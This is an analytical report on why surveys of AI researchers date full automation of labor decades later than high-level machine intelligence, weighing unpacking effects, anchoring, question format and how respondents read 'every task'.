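If the support for "all done" is the same under both questionnaires, dividing one group's odds by the other's shows how many times as much support "not yet" had in the occupations group as in the other. The same calculation works for experiments in which psychologists listed the alternatives. The figures below were calculated for this report from published medians and averages, not by AI Impacts or the psychologists.

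| Comparison | Odds of the alternative, packed | Odds of the alternative, with parts named | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL, both at 20 years (10% and 0.01%) | 9 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 | about 1,100 |
| HLMI at 40 years and FAOL at 50 years (30% and 3%) | 2.3 to 1 | 32 to 1 | about 14 |
| Physicians, "none of the above" (50% and 69%) | 1 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | about 2.2 |
| Physicians, anything but gastroenteritis (69% and 84%) | 2.2 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 | about 2.4 |
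| Students, any other major, largest of six shifts (53% and 62%) | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | about 1.4 |

The gap in the surveys is several times larger than any in these experiments, and hundreds of times larger in the first row. AI Impacts pointed out the first-row gap in 2016, calling it a difference of "a factor of a thousand".

That row deserves little weight because small changes in a probability near zero have a large effect on the odds. If the median for FAOL had been 0.1%, the factor would be 111, and if it had been 1%, the factor would be 11. Few people have carefully considered whether a milestone has a 0.01% or a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, and many would round either one to zero. At 10 years the median for FAOL was exactly 0%, which makes the factor infinite, so it can't be a meaningful measure of how strong the framing effect is.

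Estimates of small probabilities can be very unstable. In an extreme example that Grace and colleagues mention, Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format, and were much lower when people first saw examples of events with very low odds. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may make them less susceptible to this, though not necessarily immune.

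The second row is more reliable, because neither of its medians is very close to zero. If anything, it understates the gap, because it gives FAOL ten more years to happen. The fixed-probabilities answers give a rough check. The median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance of happening within 50 years, or odds of 9 to 1 against. The median for an even chance of HLMI was 40 years, so the odds of HLMI by year 50 should have been even or better, which makes the factor at least 9.

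The factor of 14 compares the odds at the medians of two groups of different people, so it doesn't measure a change in any one person's odds. If the longer questionnaire would multiply every researcher's odds by the same number, it would multiply the odds at the median by that number too. But if it affects some people much more than others, the factor describes only how the two medians differ.

For support theory to explain a factor of 14, the bare phrase "not yet" would need to have only about 7% of the support it had once people had thought about occupations. The first experiment by Koehler and colleagues gives some idea of what is normal. The discount *w* is the share of support that the three rival majors kept when packed into "some other major". Calculated from the students' ratings and judged probabilities for each course and major, it ranges from about 0.22 to 0.73. Fully undoing that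 discount would multiply the support for the alternative by 1.4 to 4.5.

However, there were only three rival majors, and there are hundreds of occupations. A category with more parts can lose more support when they are packed together. Suppose that "not yet" starts with the support of one typical obstacle, and that after unpacking, the five occupations in the questionnaire and a remainder each contribute that much. Its support then rises sixfold. A 14-fold rise would require some obstacles to be much stronger than typical, with little double counting. That is possible, but it is far from what experiments have measured.

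The numbers also don't fit one detail of the theory well. According to Koehler and colleagues, people discount the alternative less when the focal hypothesis is weak. HLMI was weaker at 20 years (10%) than at 40 (30%), so naming its obstacles should have made less difference at 20 years and the factor should have been smaller, but it was about 80 times larger than at 40 years. With a median of 1% instead of 0.01%, the factor at 20 years would have been 11 and the conflict would disappear, so this may be another effect of answers near zero.

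The mismatch looks smaller in years. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 40 years and 9 to 1 odds within 100. If the odds grow at a steady percentage rate in between, a shift in odds as large as the physicians' would delay the 50% date by about 20 years, from 40 to roughly 60. The median 50% date for FAOL was 90 years. An unpacking effect of ordinary size could therefore account for about two-fifths of the 50-year gap between these medians, if AI researchers respond to lists of occupations as strongly as physicians respond to lists of diseases. To explain the whole gap, unpacking would have to change the odds by a factor of about 6.

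### When the list comes before the question

An obvious objection is that the FAOL question asks about "all occupations", a packed description that lists no obstacles. Truck drivers and surgeons appear in the questions before it, but in the pet experiment by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, examples that students had memorised beforehand made no difference to their answers.

Memorising a word is a shallow task, however, and the survey's respondents had the more demanding task of estimating when machines would master each occupation. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, used a procedure much closer to this. He showed 32 men with experience of planning searches a map of a forest where a deer hunter had gone missing, with a search area marked on it. They gave the probability that the hunter was inside the area and the probability that he was outside. Half of them then judged five routes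 by which he could have left, one at a time, while the other half judged five sections of the search area. Finally, everyone judged "inside" and "outside" again.

The planners who judged the routes initially gave "outside" an average probability of 19%. Their probabilities for the five routes added up to 72%, but when they judged "outside" again, they gave it only 22%. Among those who judged the sections inside the area, the average for "outside" fell from 16% to 14%. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, so thinking about the parts did affect judgments of the packed whole. The effect was small, with the odds of "outside" rising by a factor of about 1.2 and only 11 of the 32 planners changing their answers in the predicted direction.

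More experience didn't make the planners less likely to show the effect. It appeared in 8 of the 16 with more experience and 3 of the 16 with less, though Hill didn't find a statistically significant difference.

Hill's planners had already given a number for "outside", and people often stick to their earlier answers. Respondents to the AI survey had given no earlier answer for FAOL, so the occupations could have influenced them more. Still, a factor of 1.2 gives little reason to expect a factor of 14. If the earlier questions do account for most of the gap, they may do so other than by unpacking, for example by giving respondents a late date to start from.

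### Easy jobs on the list

The choice of occupations may also matter, because a weak example can lower the support for a category, as asthma did for natural deaths. Two of the four named occupations, truck driver and retail salesperson, are weak obstacles to full automation. Somebody who has just decided that these jobs will soon be automated might find "not yet" less convincing and give FAOL an earlier date.

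The questions about surgeons and AI researchers have the opposite effect. Then, immediately before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This was designed to bring up roughly the strongest obstacle each respondent could think of, and the median forecast for it was 100 years.

If people forecast a later date for FAOL because they have named obstacles to it, how much later should depend on which obstacles they have in mind. Asking only about truck drivers and salespeople should make the forecast date very little later, or even earlier. Asking only for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated should make it later by almost as much as the full set of questions does. If both versions produced the same late date, the obstacles would not explain the delay.

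## Does listing parts also change predicted dates?

Support theory is about probabilities, but half of the survey's respondents gave years. The closest evidence on how lists affect forecast dates comes from experiments in which people estimate how long a task takes.

### Listing the steps of a task

People often predict that they will finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. Kruger and Evans (2004) suspected that people make this error partly because they think of the task as a whole and overlook some of its steps. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) describes one of Kruger and Evans's tests, in which participants predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for predicted more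 days than those who did not.

These participants wrote their own lists, so they can't have taken the items as hints from the experimenter. The survey questions about full automation of labor (FAOL) combine both methods by naming four occupations and asking respondents to think of a fifth. According to a summary by the company Full Focus, Kruger and Evans also found that listing steps helped more when tasks were more complicated.

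Later results are mixed. *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019) cites six studies in which unpacking a task generally led to longer estimates, and two, by Byram (1997) and Jørgensen (2004), in which it made no difference. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthens estimates only under *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than a lack of knowledge. An AI forecast involves both kinds of uncertainty, so it's unclear which result applies.

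In one of the six, *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students to estimate how long they would take to write programs, both for whole projects and for the subtasks. The students also gave ranges, which were far too narrow. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of their estimates, where almost none should have. Breaking the projects into subtasks did not widen the ranges. So even when listing the parts lengthens a forecast, the forecaster may remain just as overconfident.

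Remembered durations show something close to subadditivity. Roy and colleagues had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then estimate how long each had taken and how long the whole study had taken. The three separate estimates added up to more than the actual time, while the estimate for the whole was too low. The whole even included time spent reading instructions, which the parts left out. The same people gave all four answers in a row and still didn't make them agree, whereas in most of the probability experiments different people judged the whole and the parts.

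### Quick steps and slow steps

Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested whether people's time estimates depend on which steps a question names. In one experiment, 152 Italian students estimated how long they would need to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. In two others, students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date after a run.

| Task | Step named in the question | Average estimate |
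|---|---|---|
| Formatting a document | None | 8.5 minutes |
| | Adding italics and boldface | 6.2 minutes |
| | Adding phonetic characters | 12.7 minutes |
| Preparing for a date | None | 58 minutes |
| | Taking off jogging clothes | 74 minutes |
| | Putting on the chosen clothes | 49 minutes |
| Preparing for a date (new group) | None | 49 minutes |
| | Taking a shower | 65 minutes |
| | Getting dressed | 58 minutes |

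Naming a quick step shortened the estimate for the document, although the work was the same. This resembles the question about pets, where mentioning horses lowered the probability that Sarah hates some of them. Naming a slow step seemed to lengthen the estimate, but the difference from the group with no named step was not statistically significant after adjusting for computer skills.

In the first date experiment, only the difference between the two groups with a named step was significant. Both steps take little time, but undressing comes at the start of the preparations and putting on the chosen clothes comes at the end. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people picture what comes after the named step in more detail than what comes before it. Students who read about putting on their clothes listed about as many activities as those who read about undressing, but allowed less time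 for each (8.7 minutes compared with 13.6).

In the last experiment, the named steps were ones students would have thought of anyway, and none of the differences was significant. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had predicted this.

These results only modestly support the idea that a list could make a predicted date decades later. Compared with a question that named no step, the largest increases were about 1.5-fold for the document and 1.3-fold for the date. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast put a 50% chance of FAOL 2.25 times as far away as a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

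### Durations add up, but dates don't

If the steps of a task must be done one after another, the task takes the sum of their durations. A report that takes three days to research, four to write and two to edit takes nine days. Forgetting any step, however small, makes the prediction too short by the length of that step. Someone who forgets the editing will predict seven days, and remembering it raises the prediction to nine.

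Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that when durations are uncertain, only expected, or average, durations can safely be added. Suppose that each of three steps usually takes two days but has a one-in-four chance of taking six. The most likely durations add up to six days, but the expected duration of each step is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6, or three days, so the expected total is nine. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three take two days is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

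Occupations are different because machines can master several at once. If machines can drive trucks in 10 years, perform surgery in 30 and do AI research in 50, they can do all three in 50 years, not 90. The date for "all" is the latest date on the list, so remembering another occupation changes it only if that occupation will take longer than 50 years. Remembering retail salespeople, at 13 years, doesn't change it.

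Uncertainty makes extra occupations matter a little more. For example, two occupations might each have a 50% chance of being automatable within 50 years and a 71% chance within 65. If they are independent, the chance that machines can do both is only 25% within 50 years and reaches 50% at about 65 years (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.50). Adding a second occupation just as hard as the first therefore delays the 50% date by about 15 years. If the same breakthrough would automate both, there is no delay.

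So a coherent forecaster should respond less to a list of occupations than to a list of steps, unless the list of occupations includes an obstacle at least about as hard as those they already had in mind. The FAOL questions include such obstacles, since the median dates for AI researchers and for an occupation among the last to be automated were both later than the median date for HLMI.

The wait for a milestone can also be the sum of the times taken by consecutive steps. A forecaster might allow 15 years to find better algorithms, then 10 to build capable robots with them, and another 10 to make the robots cheaper than workers, for a total of 35. Someone who had forgotten the last step should add the full 10 years on remembering it. A list of consecutive research steps should therefore affect predicted dates more reliably than a list of jobs, which is the only kind of list in the survey.

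### Forecasts for the distant future

Bilgin and Brenner (2008) found that unpacking affects probability judgments more for distant events than for near ones. If this also holds for events decades away, unpacking could matter more for AI forecasts than for a doctor's diagnosis or a mechanic's estimate.

Their explanation draws on *construal level theory*, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love when the wedding is a year away, but about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel the day before. If people leave out the details of distant events, a list of parts would add more details they hadn't considered than it would for near events.

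But the same theory can also predict that unpacking has a weaker effect for distant tasks. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, reasoned that people who think abstractly about a distant task have its steps less readily in mind, and so have less to unpack. Five studies tested this and related predictions, and found that unpacking lengthened predicted completion times less for distant tasks. Probabilities and completion times may differ in this way. Still, because the theory can explain a stronger effect in one case and a weaker effect in the other, it is a poor guide to forecasts for the next century.

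The premise that people think more abstractly about the distant future is also in doubt. Calderon and colleagues repeated a well-known 1998 experiment on it with 2,941 participants, as part of a project involving 78 laboratories. Distance in time changed how abstractly people described actions by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original. This result doesn't refute Bilgin and Brenner's finding about probabilities, which could have another cause, but it removes much of the reason to extend that finding to horizons of 50 or 100 years.

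The survey medians don't settle whether the gap between HLMI and FAOL grows for more distant dates, because the answer depends on how one measures the gap. In 2016, the difference grew from 35 years for a 10% chance to 50 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance, but the ratio fell from 3.3 for a 10% chance to 2 for a 90% chance.

### One milestone, two kinds of answer

The surveys also produced different dates for the same milestone depending on how the question was asked. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, answers from people who gave years (the fixed-probabilities format) implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers from people who gave probabilities (the fixed-years format) implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts had already seen the same pattern for most milestones when it tested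 the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, so the effect isn't limited to AI researchers.

The 2023 dates depend partly on the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers. If a respondent gives HLMI a 30% chance at the furthest horizon, the date when it reaches 50% has to be read off the fitted curve. The 2016 medians avoid this problem. Respondents who gave years expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 40 years, at the median, but those who gave probabilities put the chance at 40 years at a median of 30%.

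Taking medians can't have created this difference. If half of the researchers think HLMI becomes 50% likely within 40 years, then half of them give it at least a 50% chance of arriving by then, so the median probability for 40 years should be 50%. Because the researchers were randomly assigned, the two groups should agree apart from sampling error.

The 2016 results allow nine comparisons of this kind, in which both groups' medians refer to the same number of years.

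| Years ahead | Milestone | Chance, from people who gave years | Chance, from people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Truck driver | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | Surgeon | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | Truck driver | 90% | 75% |
| 20 | Retail salesperson | 90% | 60% |
| 40 | HLMI | 50% | 30% |
| 50 | Surgeon | 90% | 50% |
| 50 | AI researcher | 50% | 10% |
| 50 | An occupation among the last | 10% | 3.5% |
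| 50 | All occupations (FAOL) | 10% | 3% |

Support theory doesn't directly explain why forecasts differ when people are asked for a probability by a given year rather than the year at which the probability reaches 50%. Both questions involve the same two hypotheses, that the event will happen by then and that it won't. People who give a probability compare the support for each, and people who give a year look for when the support is equal. Someone who chooses year 40 should therefore also give a probability of 50% for year 40. Neither question lists more parts than the other. The time horizons also overlap, since "within 20 years" includes "within 10 years", whereas physicians judged the chance that a patient would die in separate periods.

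The revised theory, which gives the alternative an extra weight *k*, explains the gap little better. If *k* is 1 for people who give years, then for people who give probabilities it would have to be about 2.3 to turn 50% into 30% for HLMI, 9 for the question about AI researchers, and 1 for the question about truck drivers at 10 years. Because *k* has to change this much from question to question, it only describes the gap and doesn't explain it.

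### What might explain the format gap?

*Anchoring* is a better candidate. Someone who gives years starts with an early date, for a 10% chance. If they adjust it too little, their date for 50% will be too early. Someone who gives probabilities starts with the nearest horizon, where the chance of HLMI is close to zero. If they adjust that too little, their later probabilities will be too low. Anchoring would therefore make HLMI seem to arrive sooner when people give years than when they give probabilities, as the surveys show.

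Roy and colleagues found that an error in a first estimate can carry over to later ones. In their study with the song and the news report, people overestimated the length of the news but not of the song. Those who heard the news first also gave longer estimates for the questionnaire and for the whole study. The participants were estimating past durations, but Roy and colleagues cite other research in which anchors changed predictions of future durations.

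Anchoring fits most of the table. The formats differ by at most 5 percentage points at 10 years, the first horizon that respondents judged, and by up to 40 at later horizons. The 50% date for truck drivers is an exception. It was a second answer, so anchoring should have made it too early, yet it agrees with the other group's first answer. A survey could test the explanation by reversing the order, so that respondents begin with the 90% date or the 50-year horizon. If anchoring causes the gap, the gap should then shrink or change direction.

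*Overconfident ranges* could explain another part of the gap, at the 90% dates. If researchers who give years make their ranges too narrow, as Connolly and Dean's students did, their 90% dates will be too early. Researchers who give probabilities should then put the chance at those dates below 90%, and they did, at 75%, 60% and 50%. Narrow ranges should also make the 10% dates too late, so the group giving probabilities should put the chance at those dates above 10%, but it gave 5%, 3.5% and 3%. Narrow ranges also needn't move the 50% date, so they can't explain the difference for HLMI. Connolly and Dean's students gave wider ranges after a procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits, and researchers could try that procedure in a survey with the fixed-probabilities format.

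The question format may also influence the answers. "How many years until a 90% chance?" presupposes that the chance will eventually reach 90%. A researcher who thinks HLMI has only a 60% chance of *ever* arriving might set that doubt aside and answer as if it were certain to arrive. The probability they actually assign to HLMI arriving by their 50% year would then be 0.6 × 50%, or 30%, which happens to match the HLMI medians. But for retail salespeople, the same calculation implies only a 67% chance that their work will ever become automatable, while the people who gave probabilities put the chance at 91.5% within 50 years. Such doubts may matter for the hardest milestones, but they can't be the whole explanation.

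Research on how people perceive the future offers weaker explanations for the gap between the two formats. *Distance From a Distance* describes evidence that a given delay influences choices less when it begins further in the future. A researcher might likewise treat the 30 years between the second and third horizons as a short time and raise the probability too little. But the same researcher, if asked for years instead, should also give late dates, because many more years would have to pass before the probability seemed noticeably higher. A distorted sense of time creates a gap only if it affects answers in one format more than in the other.

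*The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* reports that people give lower probabilities when they think abstractly. If a 50-year horizon makes respondents think abstractly, their probabilities could be too low. But Calderon and colleagues found only a very weak link between distance and abstraction.

Whatever causes the format gap doesn't cause the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the survey used both formats for both milestones, and respondents expected FAOL later than HLMI in each format.

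## Could the questionnaire itself explain the gap?

The questionnaires about HLMI (machines can do every task) and FAOL (machines can do every occupation) differ in several ways besides whether they make people think about particular jobs. Any of these other differences might have led people to give later dates for FAOL, and unpacking can explain only the part of the gap that they don't.

In 2016, AI Impacts wanted to elicit forecasts of human-level AI in several ways, so that the bias of any one wording would matter less. Asking about jobs first was one of those ways, and AI Impacts didn't intend FAOL to be a separate milestone from HLMI. In the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the FAOL section still has the working title "HLMI via jobs".

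### The raw answers

Some of the gap could come from the analysis rather than the questions, because the headline dates depend on fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts lists the median answers from 2023 before this processing.

| Milestone | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the last horizon |
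|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

The gap already appears in individual answers. Among people who gave years, the median respondent expected an even chance of FAOL 50 years later than an even chance of HLMI, the same as in 2016. Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves, which often miss one of a person's three points, with flexible curves that pass through all of them, and the combined forecast barely changed.

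Averaging matters more, because researchers disagree so sharply about FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near 0% and another near 100%. Suppose that 52 of 100 respondents are certain that FAOL will arrive by 2080, and the other 48 are certain that it won't arrive before 2300. The average probability passes 50% by 2080. If three of the 52 join the other group, the average stays at 49% until 2300. Real opinions are less extreme, but a split like this helps explain how the date for FAOL could move by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, and why the average curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843, while the one for HLMI reaches it in 2110.

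Much of the FAOL curve is also extrapolated, because the median answer from people who gave probabilities was only 10% at their furthest horizon.

The 50-year gap between the raw medians is therefore a safer measure than the 69-year gap between the headline dates. Adamczewski's combined forecast gives the two sets of answers equal weight and reaches 50% in 2073, but combining them doesn't explain why they differ.

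The gap in probabilities is also less extreme in the 2023 medians. At 20 years, the odds against FAOL were about 21 times the odds against HLMI, compared with about 1,100 times in 2016. Even a factor of 21 is far more than unpacking has produced in experiments.

### A ladder of dates

Someone who has just given dates for several jobs may feel that the date for "all occupations" should be later than all their earlier answers, and add some years to be safe. The late date would then come from a wish to look consistent, and the same person might have given a much earlier date if asked about "all occupations" first.

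This explanation only works if respondents have already given dates, whereas unpacking only requires them to have considered the obstacles to automation. If respondents described what makes surgery hard to automate without saying when machines could do it, they would have no dates to stay consistent with, but unpacking should still delay their forecast for FAOL.

The questions run only roughly from the earliest expected automation to the latest. The four named occupations appear in a single grid, where the retail salesperson follows the surgeon even though respondents expected machines to take over sales much sooner.

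If people added years at every step, their median date for FAOL should have been later than the one for the occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. In 2016, though, the two medians were about the same.

The order of the questions may have affected answers one step before the FAOL question. At all three probabilities, the median wait for an occupation among the last to be automated was exactly twice as long as for the AI researcher's job (100 years compared with 50 for an even chance). Perhaps respondents believed that the hardest job would take twice as long as their own. But someone who had already written "50 years" could easily choose the next big round number for a harder job, and that number would then carry over to their FAOL answer.

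A ladder could also explain why AI researchers got a later date than HLMI, since the difference in years was only 10 (50 compared with 40). It explains the answers given as probabilities less well. At 20 years, people who gave probabilities put the AI researcher's job at 1%, HLMI at 10% and surgeons at 20%. If they wanted to place AI researchers after surgeons, they didn't need to go as low as 1%.

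In 2016, AI Impacts attributed the gap entirely to the sequence of questions, writing that "Asking people about specific jobs massively changes HLMI forecasts." The survey doesn't establish that, because the wording changed along with the sequence.

### Had the respondents thought about it?

A harsher reading of the gap is that the researchers had never thought seriously about the question and their forecasts are close to worthless. If so, there would be little point in looking for a subtle psychological cause.

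The order of the questions softens this verdict. By the time respondents reached FAOL, they had given 15 numbers about five occupations, one of which they had picked themselves. The people who answered about HLMI in the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires had not worked through such questions first. Giving a different answer after more thought is not a sign of carelessness. Still, the gap suggests that few respondents had a settled view of when machines will outperform people at everything, because a page of questions about jobs shouldn't shift such a view by half a century.

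If the gap comes from a lack of thought, it should be smaller among respondents who had thought a lot about the timing of HLMI. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to it, with answers from "very little" to "a great deal". If the 7.6% who had thought about it extensively were spread evenly, there would be about 130 of them in the HLMI group and 60 in the FAOL group in 2023, which should be enough to tell a gap of 50 years from one of 10.

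### Wars, collapses and other disruptions

Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Grace and colleagues mention this among the differences that might matter. A respondent who worries about a world war or a collapse of research funding should set that worry aside for HLMI but is free to forecast a later date for FAOL because of it.

The 2023 medians make it possible to work out how worried respondents would have to be. If HLMI implies FAOL, then for any year

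P(FAOL) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI if there is no disruption)

At 20 years, the median was 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI. The chance of no disruption can therefore be at most 0.02 / 0.30, or about 7%, so respondents would have to be at least 93% sure that something will disrupt science within 20 years.

The respondents' other answers rule this out. The questions about single occupations don't include the instruction either. In 2023, the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance that machines can replace retail salespeople at 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50. If science had a 93% chance of breaking down before year 20 and staying down for decades, the probability could rise by only about 7 percentage points after that, but it rose by 40.

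More ordinary worries about disruption would lower the FAOL forecast modestly. A respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance by some year, and sees a one-in-five risk that a disruption will prevent it, should give FAOL about 40%, but the median for FAOL at the last horizon was 10%. Few respondents probably noticed the missing sentence anyway, since none saw both versions.

### Feasible or adopted?

"Full automation of labor" sounds like a change to an economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) sounds more like an invention. For full automation, respondents may have pictured a world in which nobody has a job, and allowed time for regulation, strikes, investment and customers who prefer a human. The fixed-years questions reinforce the contrast by using "exists" for HLMI and "will happen" for full automation of labor.

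Both definitions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and the FAOL questionnaire repeats the reminder when it asks for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable. People skim instructions, so this doesn't settle the matter, but the answers are stronger evidence. The phrase "full automation of labor" first appears in the final question, while the earlier ones ask when an occupation will be "fully automatable". If the phrase made people think of adoption, their forecast for FAOL should have been much later than their forecast for the last occupation. The 2016 medians show no such jump, so adoption could explain the gap only if respondents were already thinking about it when they dated that occupation, right after a reminder not to.

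The same evidence counts against a more psychological version, in which researchers give later dates for FAOL because they dislike the thought of mass unemployment or of machines in charge. A researcher who is upset by the thought of automating "all occupations" would probably also be upset by the thought of automating the last one.

### What counts as a task?

Respondents may also have taken "every task" to mean less than all the work people do, in which case HLMI as they understood it would be easier to reach than FAOL.

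Respondents might have thought of tasks as mental and of physical work as belonging only to occupations. If so, the jobs that need skilled hands should be the ones forecast to come later than HLMI. The 2016 medians show the reverse. The median time to an even chance was 30 years for surgeons, 40 for HLMI and 50 for AI researchers, who work mostly with their heads.

Or they might have thought of tasks as narrow and well specified, like the benchmarks AI researchers work with every day, which have a clear input and a score. But much of a researcher's job is deciding which problem is worth working on, noticing that a result looks wrong, and persuading colleagues. Someone could believe that machines will soon beat people at anything with a clear specification and still expect them to struggle with the rest of the job.

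This reading fits the late date forecast for automating AI researchers. It also fits the 2023 forecasts, which put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than any of the survey's 39 specific tasks, including producing a machine learning paper. However, the tasks had to meet a lower standard. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, but counted an occupation as automatable only when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

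Another part of the survey suggests that researchers don't firmly believe in a long delay between tasks and occupations. AI Impacts repeated the definition of HLMI, told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point, and asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within 30 years of that point. The median answer was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2023. Machines like that would have automated every occupation or come very close. So when one question mentioned both HLMI and professions, the typical respondent expected to get from one to something beyond FAOL in 30 years or less. (The comparison with the 50-year gap is rough, because the medians of two uncertain waits don't simply add up.)

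Respondents could still have read "task" narrowly when nothing on the page made them think of jobs. Their comments may provide direct evidence of this. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the survey showed some respondents an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the question. Comparing the comments about HLMI with those about FAOL would be a better way to learn how people read "task" than inferring it from the dates they forecast.

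### The last few tasks

Even people who agree on what a task is may disagree on how literally to take "every". For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They avoided the word "every" by asking when AI systems would be able to do given shares of all the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human.

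| Share of paid tasks | Median years until a 50% chance | Respondents who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 25 | 6 |
| 99% | 50 | 15 |

Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine out of every hundred tasks, but it doubled the predicted wait. More people also thought it would never happen, and all 15 people who answered "never" to any question did so for 99%.

The table stops at 99%, but "every" means more than that. Going from 90% to 99% takes 25 years and cuts the share of tasks left for people tenfold, from 10% to 1%. If each further tenfold reduction also took 25 years, machines would reach 99.9% in 75 years and 99.99% in 100. On that scale, the 2016 median for HLMI (40 years) lies between 90% and 99% of tasks, and the median for FAOL (90 years) lies between 99.9% and 99.99%.

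This extrapolation is only an illustration, because it combines two surveys with different respondents, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not require machines to be cheaper than people. Their questions also went up in steps, from 50% to 99%, so respondents may have given some of the longer waits just to put each answer after the one before. But the extrapolation shows that small differences in how people read "every" could put their forecasts 50 years apart. A respondent asked about "every task" might think of nearly all tasks and disregard a few strange exceptions, while one who has just named the hardest occupation they can think of can't disregard it.

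Other survey designers have treated the difference as real. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a later survey of machine learning researchers, asked about "almost all economically relevant tasks" and called this *human-level* machine intelligence to distinguish it from *high-level* machine intelligence.

Loose reading of "all" is hard to separate from unpacking, because naming an exceptional job both adds an obstacle and leads respondents to take "all" more literally. The two explanations make different predictions when the question states a threshold. If one group forecast when machines could do 99% of tasks, and another forecast when they could do 99% of the work in all occupations, neither could read "every" as "almost every". If loose reading caused the gap, it should then mostly close. If unpacking caused it, asking about surgeons and AI researchers first should still lead to later forecasts.

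### How much can wording and context do?

Context can change estimates: giving laypeople example odds changed their estimates of existential risk by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI researchers may be less sensitive to it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents to a question about AI safety research an extra example of such research, and found that it made no difference. But that question asked how much society should prioritise the research, and people may hold firmer opinions about priorities than about dates.

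In a closer comparison from the same survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different questions about extinction. One group was asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Another was asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome.

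| Described cause | Responses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so its probability should not be higher. AI researchers as a group nevertheless rated it higher, even though these questions involved no earlier list of occupations, no difference between tasks and jobs, and no dates to keep consistent. A specific cause may bring a more convincing story to mind than a general one, and support theory permits this kind of reversal.

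The effect is much smaller than the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Going from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the odds, about as much as a longer list of diagnoses did among physicians, while the means suggest that the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.25. People often answer 5% or 10%, so a slight shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The comparison makes it more believable that AI researchers' forecasts depend on how a question describes an event, but it gives no reason to think that the description alone could separate two forecasts by 50 years.

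### Random tasks as a natural experiment

Respondents might also treat the examples they see as typical of everything the question covers. People who have just considered folding laundry and writing a pop song may take "every task" to mean "every task like those", while people who have just considered surgery and AI research may picture more demanding work when asked about "all occupations".

The survey seems ideal for testing this because it gave each respondent four of the specific tasks at random. If examples shape what people mean by "every task", respondents who got hard tasks should give later dates for HLMI.

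In two of the three rounds, however, people forecast HLMI before they saw any of the specific tasks. The 2016 and 2022 questionnaires label the HLMI section "1 of 7" and the task section "5 of 7". The only example people had seen by then was the jury member in the definition, so easy examples can't have made HLMI seem close in those years. Typical examples could still have made FAOL seem distant, because people saw the occupations before they forecast it.

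AI Impacts changed "the order and flow of the questions" for 2023, so anyone running the test on that round should first check which section came first. If the tasks came first, the 2023 data suit the test. Respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. If every set of four tasks was equally likely to be assigned, about half the respondents got at least one of the six hard tasks and half got none, which would divide the 1,714 HLMI forecasts into two groups of roughly 850.

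The comparison has to use other people's judgments of how hard the assigned tasks are. Someone who expects slow AI progress will give late dates both for their four tasks and for HLMI, so a correlation between a person's own answers would not show that the examples affected the HLMI date. The tasks themselves, however, were assigned at random.

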